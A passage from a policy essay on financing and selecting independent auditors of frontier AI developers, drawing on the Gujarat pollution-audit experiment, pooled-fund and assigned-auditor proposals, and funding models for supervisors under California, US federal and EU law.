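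The government would have to judge the audits themselves, for instance by having a second auditor repeat some of them. This is probably the best answer to Scholl's objection, though he doesn't discuss it. The government would still have to be willing to revoke an auditor's licence. Scholl observes that after Andersen's clients left, governments avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few remained, and the auditor of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was fined only $745,000. Freedman himself told NPR that only a few dozen AI evaluators exist worldwide, and far fewer could audit a frontier developer.

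Assigning auditors at random would also prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl replies that IVOs would then have no reason to compete, which removes much of the case for a market.

### Which safeguards help

Nearly everyone agrees on banning pay that depends on an audit's result, but even with a ban, an auditor that wants its contract renewed has an incentive to avoid criticizing the developer. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $840,000 a year regardless of its findings, and the contract has a 90% chance of renewal each year. Once renewed, the contract lasts ten more years on average. If a critical report cuts the chance of the next renewal from 90% to 50%, the auditor can expect to lose 0.4 × 10 × $840,000, or about $3.4 million, which is four times its annual fee.

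A single fixed term of, say, four years would remove most of this pressure if the developer could neither end it early nor renew it. The developer might then be stuck with a poor auditor, so a supervisor would need the power to approve a dismissal. Illinois could have included a rule like this without spending public money.

Rotation also limits how close an auditor gets to its client, but the DSA's ten-year maximum, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, is too long for frontier AI. The factory study suggests rotating individual auditors, which a large firm can do without losing what it has learned about the client. This is harder for an evaluator with only a few specialists in each kind of risk, and rules that forced such evaluators to rotate might push the work towards large consulting firms with more conflicts of interest.

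A ban on other business is most useful against those conflicts, and its wording determines which firms can still compete. The DSA bars only services related to the matters under audit, so a firm could probably help a platform with something unrelated. The researchers' letter would exclude any evaluator with significant other business. This broader rule is safer but would rule out many of the firms large enough to expand quickly. During a transition period, regulators could let conflicted firms do routine checks but not judge whether a model is safe to release.

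The right to publish gives an auditor a way to resist pressure after it finds a problem. Charnock and colleagues propose letting the developer redact narrow categories of sensitive information and having the auditor state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Readers could then tell a harmless redaction from one that hid the main finding. The auditor would still need regulators or customers to read the report and act on it.

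Evaluators have also tried to set minimum terms together. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard's conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators with a conflict of interest should step aside. Evaluators that adopt the standard also answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

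NPR describes disclosures by SecureBio and METR. SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test Astra before release, but that it received only four, even after narrowing its assessment. AEF-1 notes that at least 20 are often necessary. METR disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

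Readers can use such disclosures to decide how far to trust an assessment, but the disclosures didn't get SecureBio the other 16 days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and that the law should specify how extensive evaluations must be. It might help if evaluators jointly refused to work on worse terms, but a developer could always turn to an evaluator outside the group.

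AEF-1 could gain legal force through Illinois law. The state's Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any, and few exist for frontier AI. If the Attorney General or a court accepted parts of AEF-1 as best practice, an auditor could tell a developer that the law did not allow auditors to accept less.

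## Separating who pays from who picks the auditor

The best evidence against letting companies choose their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

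Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200–300, less than it cost to take the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four parts:

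1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that re-checks happened but not where.
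4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked plants in the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine dust and soot, they had reported only 7% of plants as over the limit, but the re-checks showed that 59% were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at plants in the old system, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

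About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. More truthful audits changed behaviour where the regulator was prepared to act on them. It reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

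The experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The first three parts started together, and 473 plants were too few to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. A fixed fee from a pool does little if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee without doing more work, or accept a bribe.

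The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after one of their clients had recently been re-checked. Neither comparison was randomised. A government that copied only the central pool would be adopting the part with the least evidence of its own.

### How much carries over to AI

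Pollution is easier to check than a model's safety. An engineering college can put a second instrument in the same chimney ten days later, but two competent AI auditors can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A second AI audit also costs about as much as the first. In the staffing and compute examples, one model audit costs about $457,000, so repeating a fifth of the 96 audits would cost almost $9 million a year.

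The AI audit market is also much smaller than the one in Gujarat, where the plants used 42 audit firms in the first year and each visit took about a day. With around six frontier developers and a handful of qualified auditors, an auditor will soon audit the same developer again, no matter who assigns the work. The auditor may also need weeks to understand the developer's systems, which makes changing auditors often expensive. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits. They add that reputation may keep auditors more honest in concentrated markets, but that recent American history shows this isn't reliable without oversight.

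The pool in Gujarat held money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether companies would pay into such a pool or what influence they would want in return.

The direction of the result probably carries over to AI audits, because the same auditors reported differently once the client couldn't replace them and someone was checking their work. The 80% figure is specific to a market in which many auditors had been making up readings. Nobody has shown that AI auditors behave nearly as badly, so there may be less to fix.

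### A fund that selects and pays

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, propose an AI Assessment Fund that would take over both jobs from the developer. A fund of this kind could work as follows:

1. Developers pay in under a formula, whatever their last audit found.
2. The fund keeps a list of qualified auditors and checks them for conflicts of interest.
3. When an audit is due, the fund picks an auditor and agrees the scope and fee.
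4. The developer gives the auditor access and can correct factual errors, but can't end the contract.
5. The fund pays the auditor for completed work, regardless of the findings.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would rotate auditors after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and punish developers that retaliate. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that governments as well as companies should contribute to the pool. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding.

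### Auditors assigned to a developer that pays

MINT Lab reports a simpler option that Brundage has raised on X: "auditees can pay but not select". A supervisor would choose the auditor and set the fee, and the developer would pay it. Nobody would have to manage a large fund, and each developer would pay for the audits its own releases require.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses a precedent in finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm at the firm's expense.

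The supervisor would have to set the fee before the work starts, or the developer could dispute the bill for an audit it disliked. The supervisor should also collect the money in advance and pass it on to the auditor, so that the developer can't pressure the auditor by paying late.

An assigned auditor may get less help from the developer's staff. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. An assigned auditor would therefore need a legal right to see documents and interview people, which matters less when the developer has invited the auditor.

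### Payment by insurers or customers

Insurers have paid for safety inspections before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect cars, medical devices and other products in Germany. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that AI insurers could cut premiums for developers that undergo credible audits.

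But an insurer will pay only to prevent losses that it covers. Suppose a policy pays out at most $500 million and a good audit cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The audit saves the insurer an average of 0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million a year, so the insurer has no reason to spend more than that. If the catastrophe would cost society $50 billion, the same audit is worth $250 million a year to society. The insurer would buy far too little auditing, even though it has good reason to choose a strict auditor.

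Koivula and Tlaie recognise part of this problem, noting that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they can be global and affect many people at once. They want laws that make developers liable for the harm, but liability would help only up to the amount the developer and its insurer could pay.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that customers that use AI tools rarely have the information from developers that they would need to evaluate those tools. They also want each audit to cover a specific use of a model, since a model that screens job applicants carries different risks from the same model drafting emails. A bank or hospital might well pay for an audit of its own use but be less willing to pay for a check on whether thieves could steal the developer's model, because that check would mostly benefit others.

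| Arrangement | Payer | Selector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | All developers, perhaps with governments | The fund | Contributors may all prefer cheap, lenient audits |
| Assigned auditor | The audited developer | The supervisor | The developer may not cooperate |
| Insurance | The insurer, through premiums | The insurer | Covers only part of the possible harm |
| Customer payment | Companies that use the model | Those companies | Customers lack access and wait for others to pay |

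Insurers and customers could usefully pay for extra audits, but neither looks able to finance the main examination of a frontier developer.

### What the AI Assessment Fund would raise

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so that the fund grows with the industry. In July 2025 they estimated this at $10–50 million per company, based on the top companies' total capital spending of $19–100 billion. They compare this with the average fee that S&P 500 companies pay their financial auditors.

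Capital spending has since grown sharply. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $725 billion or so in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026).

| Capital spending | Contribution at 0.05% |
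|---|---|
| $19 billion (low end of the 2025 range) | $9.5 million |
| $100 billion (high end of the 2025 range) | $50 million |
| $220 billion (Amazon's 2026 plan) | $110 million |
| $725 billion (four companies' 2026 plans) | $363 million |

These figures are upper limits because the formula counts only spending on general-purpose AI, and the companies also buy other things. Even so, $363 million is about six times the staff and compute cost in the earlier examples, which is roughly $61 million a year for 116 people and 96 model audits. A rate of about 0.008% on the same spending would raise $61 million.

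Like revenue, capital spending is a poor guide to the cost of audits, because both rise when more people use the same models, which doesn't create more models to audit. The four companies' planned capital spending rose by 77% in a year, and the work of auditing them probably didn't rise as much.

The formula would also charge some of the wrong companies. A developer that rents most of its computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, reports much less capital spending than the cloud company that owns the machines. Such a developer could need more audits than Amazon but pay far less. Companies would also have some freedom to decide which buildings and chips to count as general-purpose AI spending.

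Still, large capital spending shows that a company can afford to contribute. The fund could budget for the planned audits first, then set the rate each year to raise that amount. This would break the automatic link to capital spending that Koivula and Tlaie want, but it would also stop the fund from collecting hundreds of millions of dollars before there were enough auditors to spend it on.

### The AI Safety Fund as a starting point

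Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the fund's founding members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, which combines contributions from companies and philanthropists.

The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. Koivula and Tlaie treat this as a precedent for keeping competitors at a distance from shared money. But they write that the fund "initially" adopted this model, which implies that the arrangement later changed. If so, it is a weak precedent for a fund that has to last.

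The AI Safety Fund also had an easier job because it funds safety research, whose findings don't usually determine whether a particular funder can release its next model. An audit fund would pay for work that could cost its own contributors billions of dollars. Its founding documents should therefore specify who can replace the manager, and the contributors alone should not have that power.

### Free riding and antitrust

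A voluntary fund gives each developer a reason to leave. If six developers share $61 million equally, each pays about $10 million. A developer that drops out saves this money and still benefits if the remaining audits make the public and governments less worried about AI. The other five must then pay about $12 million each or accept fewer audits.

Conditional pledges could help start a fund. Each developer would promise to pay only if a certain number of others did, so none would risk paying alone. But pledges wouldn't bring in a developer that preferred not to be audited, and that might be the one that most needed an audit.

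A law could make everyone contribute, but most current proposals would only partly do this. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, creates a system for designating auditors but doesn't require developers to use them, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require an assessment of large developers every six months. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. A group of developers could test assigned auditors for the Illinois audits by agreeing to hire whichever qualified firm an independent body named.

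Antitrust law is a second obstacle because it restricts cooperation between competitors. Large developers could use a fund to share release dates or impose high costs on small rivals. Koivula and Tlaie think that independent management would reduce these concerns. It would reduce them further if the manager also kept each developer's plans and audit findings from the others, and if a published formula set the contributions. A law that created the fund could settle the antitrust question more firmly than a private agreement.

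### Who controls the fund's board

A pooled fund protects an auditor from retaliation by a single developer, but all the contributors might want audits to be quick, cheap and lenient. If they control the fund's board, they can together choose auditors who will go easy on them.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

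*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), a proposal published by the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that a public majority on the board may not be enough. FINRA already has one, but critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities move away from the public's.

Their answer is to separate the money for different jobs:

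- Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested".
- Developers would pay for shared testing tools, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate benchmark.
- Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. One possible pairing is RAND, for its national security expertise, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, for its knowledge of civil rights.

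This division puts industry money where it can do the least harm, because a developer that pays for a test harness gains little control over what counts as a pass. But Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a source for the neutral money, which is needed every year. If it runs short, the organisation writing the standards may rely on experts whom developers lend it for free.

### Keeping the money and access in place

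Even if a fund has a good board, contributors could stop paying into it or its auditors could lose access. Developers still decide what auditors can see, so a developer could keep paying into the fund but cut off access to its internal models.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore want every agreement to commit the developer both to several years of funding and to providing access to its models, including internal ones it hasn't released, so that neither can be "quietly withdrawn". A developer could still break the contract, but it would have to do so openly.

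The contract would need to say what happens after access ends. Losing a $10 million contribution would hardly deter a developer that wanted to hide a fault in a model worth billions. The developer would care more if the fund immediately announced that access had ended, or if a regulator then refused to allow the release.

Auditors' funding is easier to protect than their access to models. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content moderation decisions, through a separate trust. A developer could similarly put five years of audit funding into a trust at the start. It then couldn't cut off the money after one bad report, although the auditors would still have to consider whether it would renew the funding after five years.

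### Matching auditors to developers

Random assignment works best when any auditor can do any job. In Gujarat, every auditor measured the same pollutants with the same methods, but a lottery for AI audits could send a cybersecurity firm to test a model for biological risks.

The fund could instead pick at random from the auditors qualified for each risk. Suppose five firms can test for cyberattacks, but one sells services based on the developer's model and two are busy. The fund would then draw from the remaining two, which is still enough to stop the developer from choosing. If only one firm remains, a random draw makes no difference and the fund has to rely on re-checks.

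At the higher assurance levels Brundage and colleagues propose, a lead auditor stays with the developer for several years and brings in specialist subcontractors as needed. A fund could adapt this structure by assigning the lead auditor for a fixed term and letting it pick specialists from an approved list. The lead auditor would have time to learn how the company works, and the fund would only need to find a few organisations able to examine a whole company.

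But this gives the lead auditor power over the specialists' future income. If it became too friendly with the developer, it could stop hiring the specialists who found the most problems. The fund could prevent this by assigning some of the specialists itself, especially for the most dangerous risks.

### How the form of payment changes what auditors catch

Choosing the auditor fairly doesn't guarantee that it will work hard. A fixed fee rewards an auditor for finishing, and a careless audit is cheaper to finish than a careful one. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to argue that trying to fix this with a bounty for each problem found can make it worse.

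In the model, an auditor first decides whether to be careful or careless. A careful auditor catches an unsafe AI company 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. Careful work costs more, so unless someone pays the difference, a careful auditor makes a profit of −1 and a careless one makes 0. AI companies can see whether their auditor is careful before they decide whether to cut corners on safety. The government can't, so it has to design a payment that careful auditors find more attractive.

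Bova et al. compare a bounty, which the government pays when an auditor catches an unsafe company, with a standing payment, which every auditor receives but loses if it misses an unsafe company. The table shows the auditor's profit when each payment is worth 1.2 and companies behave safely only if their auditor is careful.

| Payment | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
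| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Standing payment | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |

The bounty fails because a careful auditor deters companies from behaving badly and so has nobody to catch. It then stops investing in good tests, and the companies start behaving badly again. The standing payment rewards the auditor for deterring bad behaviour. It works as long as it exceeds the extra cost of careful work, which is 1 in this example.

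The researchers simulated 50 auditors and 50 AI companies over time, all of which tended to copy whichever of their peers were doing best. With bounties, almost all auditors became careless. With standing payments, many became careful when the risks were high enough to justify it, although some later became careless again. When the government paid 20% of the money as bounties, the benefits of the standing payment collapsed.

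The benefits also weakened when the model included 10 AI companies instead of 50, and fewer than 10 companies are at the frontier. The model assumes that companies can tell how careful their auditor is and that the government eventually discovers what the auditor missed. In practice, a developer might not know how good an auditor's tests are until it sees the results, and a dangerous flaw could stay hidden for years.

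The accuracy bonus in Gujarat had a similar logic to the standing payment, because auditors earned more when their results matched the re-checks, not when they found more pollution. An AI fund could hold back part of each fee and release it if a re-check found no serious omissions. It should also avoid giving the most work to the auditors who report the most problems, because this would in effect be a bounty and might tempt them to exaggerate.

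The money held back would have to be large. If careless work saves an auditor $100,000 and the fund re-checks one audit in five, the auditor must stand to lose more than $500,000 ($100,000 ÷ 0.2) to make carelessness unprofitable. That is more than the $457,000 cost of a model audit in the earlier examples. If a re-check found only 60% of the faults that a careless auditor had missed, the figure would rise to about $830,000.

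Penalties this large could also drive away good auditors. Even the careful auditor in the model misses 40% of unsafe companies, so the fund should punish carelessness rather than every missed fault. The fund could deter carelessness with smaller penalties if it re-checked more audits or refused future assignments to auditors who did poor work. Both require a supervisor that can tell whether an auditor who missed a fault was careless.

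## Paying for the supervision of auditors

Even if developers paid for every audit, someone would still have to pay for supervising the auditors. Much of that cost is fixed, and it begins before the first compulsory audit.

### The supervisor's job

Kalkar and colleagues describe a "designation and oversight body" that would approve each auditor for particular kinds of work. A firm approved to test tutoring software, for example, would need separate approval to assess a model's hacking ability. The body would also vet auditors' security and inspect some audits, chosen at random or because of high stakes or credible complaints.

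After an inspection, the body would accept the audit, accept it with corrections, or declare it materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the auditor would get no new work while the body reviewed its approval.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that other organisations write standards, certify individual evaluators, check that test methods work and settle disputes over access, so that nobody judges their own compliance with rules they wrote. But most of these organisations don't exist yet, and each would need its own managers and specialists. The proposal also covers companies that merely use AI, which would spread the fixed costs widely. A regime for about six frontier developers could start with one supervisor that has separate teams and borrows standards where it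 can.

The earlier examples allow a rough estimate of the cost. The staffing here is an assumption.

- Five people on standards, two on accreditation, six on inspections and two on complaints and sanctions make a staff of 15. At AVERI's cost of $460,000 per person, they cost $6.9 million a year.
- Having a second auditor repeat a fifth of the 96 model audits costs about $8.8 million.
- The total is $15.7 million, or about a quarter of the $61 million that the audits themselves cost.

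If the number of audits halved, the cost of supervision would fall by only 28%, because the staff would stay the same.

### SB 813: a supervisor without a fee

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026 and made its Government Operations Agency responsible for carrying out both. Under one of them, SB 813, the state will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) as having expertise in AI risk.

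The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set application requirements, approval criteria and procedures for suspending an IVO. Grounds for suspension include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any change in its funding that affects its independence.

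The company being assessed may pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law creates no fee and appropriates no money for the agency's own costs, so the agency has to use its existing budget or ask the legislature for more. California's taxpayers bear the cost either way.

Earlier drafts of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the Attorney General, and later a new state commission, charge fees to organisations that applied to be auditors and to those already approved. That power had been removed by June 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for safety well beyond it, and reviewed them at least once a year.

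The final law has no commission. It tells the agency to identify and consider standards that others have written. Lawmakers removed the fee, but they also relieved the supervisor of writing standards, one of its most expensive tasks.

Reusing standards saves money only where good ones exist, and few exist for frontier AI. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law doesn't mention paying them. A large developer can easily lend an engineer for several weeks, but a small non-profit may not be able to spare anyone. Paying participants from outside the industry would cost little and make it harder for developers to dominate the discussion.

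The legislature never published a useful estimate of what SB 813 would cost. In January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) described the cost to the state Department of Justice as "unknown, potentially significant". It also warned of extra court cases, which would cost about $10,500 in staffing per day in court. By then the bill had moved the job of approving auditors from the Attorney General to the commission, so the estimate was for the wrong body.

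SB 813 later went to the Assembly's "suspense file". According to RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026), this procedure is for bills whose cost exceeds a set threshold. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records that the bill passed with an amendment to remove "contingency language". It had been due to take effect only if AB 1405, the other auditor bill, also became law.

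### AB 1405: a fee on auditors

AB 1405 funds the supervision of auditors through registration fees. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit is one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency will set the yearly fee, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

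Auditors will pay for their own supervision. The money goes into a special fund, but the agency that supervises them can spend it only after the legislature votes to release it, so the agency still depends on the state budget.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate of $5–10 million a year to cover a website, staff, complaints and help with enforcement. It was based on a July 2025 version of the bill, and the final law has more detailed rules on independence, so the real cost could differ. The fee for each auditor will depend heavily on how many auditors register.

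| Registered auditors | Average fee if the scheme costs $5 million | Average fee if it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 500 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The registry could have hundreds of members, because the law covers audits of all kinds of AI systems. But even a $50,000 fee would be a serious expense for a small evaluator, though trivial for a firm like Accenture. The agency could base the fee on an auditor's revenue, since the law doesn't require all auditors to pay the same amount. Commercial auditors would probably pass the fee on to their clients. An evaluator like METR, which takes no payment from developers, would have to ask its donors to pay the fee if its work counted as a covered audit.

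The registration fee probably can't pay for carrying out SB 813. AB 1405 limits both the fee and the fund to the cost of administering its own chapter of state law, and SB 813 is in a different chapter. The agency also has to finish its preparations for IVOs a year before it has to set the fee. Taxpayers would then pay for the harder technical job of judging which auditors are competent, while auditors' fees cover the registry and complaints.

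### Who would report a lenient audit

Neither California law requires the agency to inspect finished audits. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited and keeps the supporting evidence for ten years. The agency may investigate after a complaint, and can remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General.

Complaints are a poor way to find lenient audits. A developer that received a lenient audit has no reason to object, and outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's employees are the most likely source of complaints. AB 1405 protects them from retaliation, but they would still be accusing their own employer. The agency has broad power to make regulations, so it could probably add routine inspections, but it would then need money for inspectors.

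Accounting firms must register, but they also have a second supervisor, the California Board of Accountancy. If the agency finds that a firm has broken the rules, it passes the case to the Board to investigate. In 2025 the Board warned the Senate committee that the bill could create overlapping responsibilities and extra costs. The final text gives the Board no share of the registration fees, although the Board's investigators may need to hire AI specialists to judge whether an accounting firm tested a model properly.

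The agency's workload could soon grow. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. SB 813 currently lets developers choose not to use IVOs. If the state made their use compulsory without adding money, it would have to supervise them on a budget meant for a voluntary system.

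Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### The bills in Congress

Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the US Department of Commerce would license the IVOs for the act's six-monthly assessments, and CAISI would develop the evaluation frameworks and standards. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on the bill in September.

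Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of American AI audit laws and bills shows who would license auditors under each one, but not who would pay for the licensing. The money would have to come from general taxation unless Congress let the Department of Commerce charge fees.

Licensing would then compete with other work, especially if CAISI both tested models and certified assessors, as OpenAI proposes. Testing a model due for release next week would seem more urgent than inspecting last year's audit, so the agency would probably postpone inspections first. Kalkar and colleagues would avoid this problem by barring the supervisor from carrying out evaluations. If Congress wanted one agency to do both, it could at least give inspections a budget that the testing teams couldn't use.

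A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also have CAISI license auditors and would protect them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection might persuade more firms to enter the market, since one missed danger could otherwise bankrupt an auditor. But the fear of lawsuits also makes auditors careful, at little cost to the supervisor. If Congress removed that fear, CAISI would need to inspect more audits to keep auditors as careful.

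States could also pay for the same supervision several times. Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs in a pilot programme, and an Ohio bill would have the Attorney General license them. Each state would need its own application process and staff who can judge AI tests. SB 813 reduces this waste slightly by directing California's agency to follow existing standards and accept reports prepared for similar rules, where practicable. States could save more by sharing a team of inspectors while keeping their own power to suspend auditors.

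### How the American audit supervisor is financed

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies, gets most of its money from an "accounting support fee" paid by listed companies and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities). It doesn't rely on a yearly vote in Congress. The fee is charged to the auditors' clients, whereas California will charge the auditors themselves for their supervision.

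The board draws up a budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve. It then divides the listed companies' part of the bill among all but the smallest of them, roughly in proportion to their market value. Companies that don't pay face legal action.

The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million for 2025 and roughly 900 staff. For 2026 the SEC approved about $362 million, a cut of around 9%, and sharply reduced board members' pay. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that part. The levy protects the PCAOB from the yearly budget process, but not from politicians who want to shrink or abolish it.

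The PCAOB can't use its fines to fill a gap in its budget, because the law directs that money to scholarships for accounting students. A supervisor of AI auditors should have a similar rule, because it would otherwise have a reason to find more violations when it was short of money.

### How the EU charges online platforms

The European Commission supervises the largest online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act and charges them for the cost. It estimates its costs for the year and divides them among the services according to their average number of monthly users in the EU. No provider has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. The fees came to about €45 million for 2023 and €58 million for 2024.

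The limit protects companies with many users and small profits, but it also means a company that made a loss pays nothing and other platforms have to cover its share.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the error.

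| | PCAOB | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Listed companies and broker-dealers | The largest online platforms and search engines |
| How they divide the bill | Mainly by market value | By number of EU users |
| Limit on each payment | None based on profit | 0.05% of worldwide net income |
| Recent size | $362 million budget for 2026 | €58 million in fees for 2024 |

Neither formula would work well for frontier AI without changes. Alphabet's market value depends heavily on search and advertising, so a levy based on market value would charge it for much more than its models. A private developer has no daily share price. A limit based on profit would be worse, because a developer that spent enough on computing power could report a loss and pay nothing in the year it released its most dangerous model.

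A supervisor could instead divide its fixed costs equally among developers above a certain revenue and charge for inspections by the number of audits. In the example, each of the six developers would pay $1.15 million for the supervisor's staff plus about $91,000 per model audit. With 16 audits each, the developers would each pay about $2.6 million a year.

### The EU AI Act and its scientific panel

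The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no similar levy on developers of general-purpose models. The EU budget pays for the AI Office that oversees them. This may help explain why a charity paid for a task force to test models on the Office's behalf.

The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of independent experts. TNW reports that the panel began on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, of whom at least 80% must come from the EU and closely associated European countries. The panel can formally warn the Commission that a model poses a specific risk at EU level, which allows the Commission to use its powers to investigate. A third of the members can together ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

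National authorities can also ask the panel for help, and the Act allows the EU to charge them for it. Governments would then pay, and a small country with a tight budget might ask for less help than it needs. The panel also cannot replace a supervisor of auditors, because its main task is to identify risks from models, not to inspect private evaluators' work.

### Levies and yearly budgets

Whether a levy ties a supervisor's budget to the fortunes of its industry depends on the levy's design. If the levy is a fixed share of developers' revenue, a 30% fall in revenue cuts the supervisor's budget by 30%. The number of models might not fall, and developers short of money might also cut their own safety work. In good years the levy would collect too much, as the AI Assessment Fund's formula would.

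The PCAOB and the European Commission each set a budget and then divide it among the companies they charge. This keeps the total stable as long as the companies can pay. But a frontier AI supervisor would have only about six payers, and losing one would raise the bill for the rest, as in a pooled fund. The PCAOB has thousands of payers, so no single company has this much influence over its budget.

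Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require payment in advance and enough reserves, and to set rules for refunds, unused money and insolvent payers. If a developer sued over its fee, as Meta and TikTok did, a supervisor with a year's costs in reserve could keep its inspectors while the case went through the courts.

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for oversight from the same pooled fund that pays for audits, with oversight as one of five accounts. The others would cover the audits themselves, a reserve for repeat audits and incidents, shared methods and new auditors, and public reporting. They don't suggest how much each should receive. An administrator short of money would be tempted to cut oversight first, because a missing inspection is less obvious than a missing audit. The law could prevent this by setting a minimum for inspections and repeat audits.

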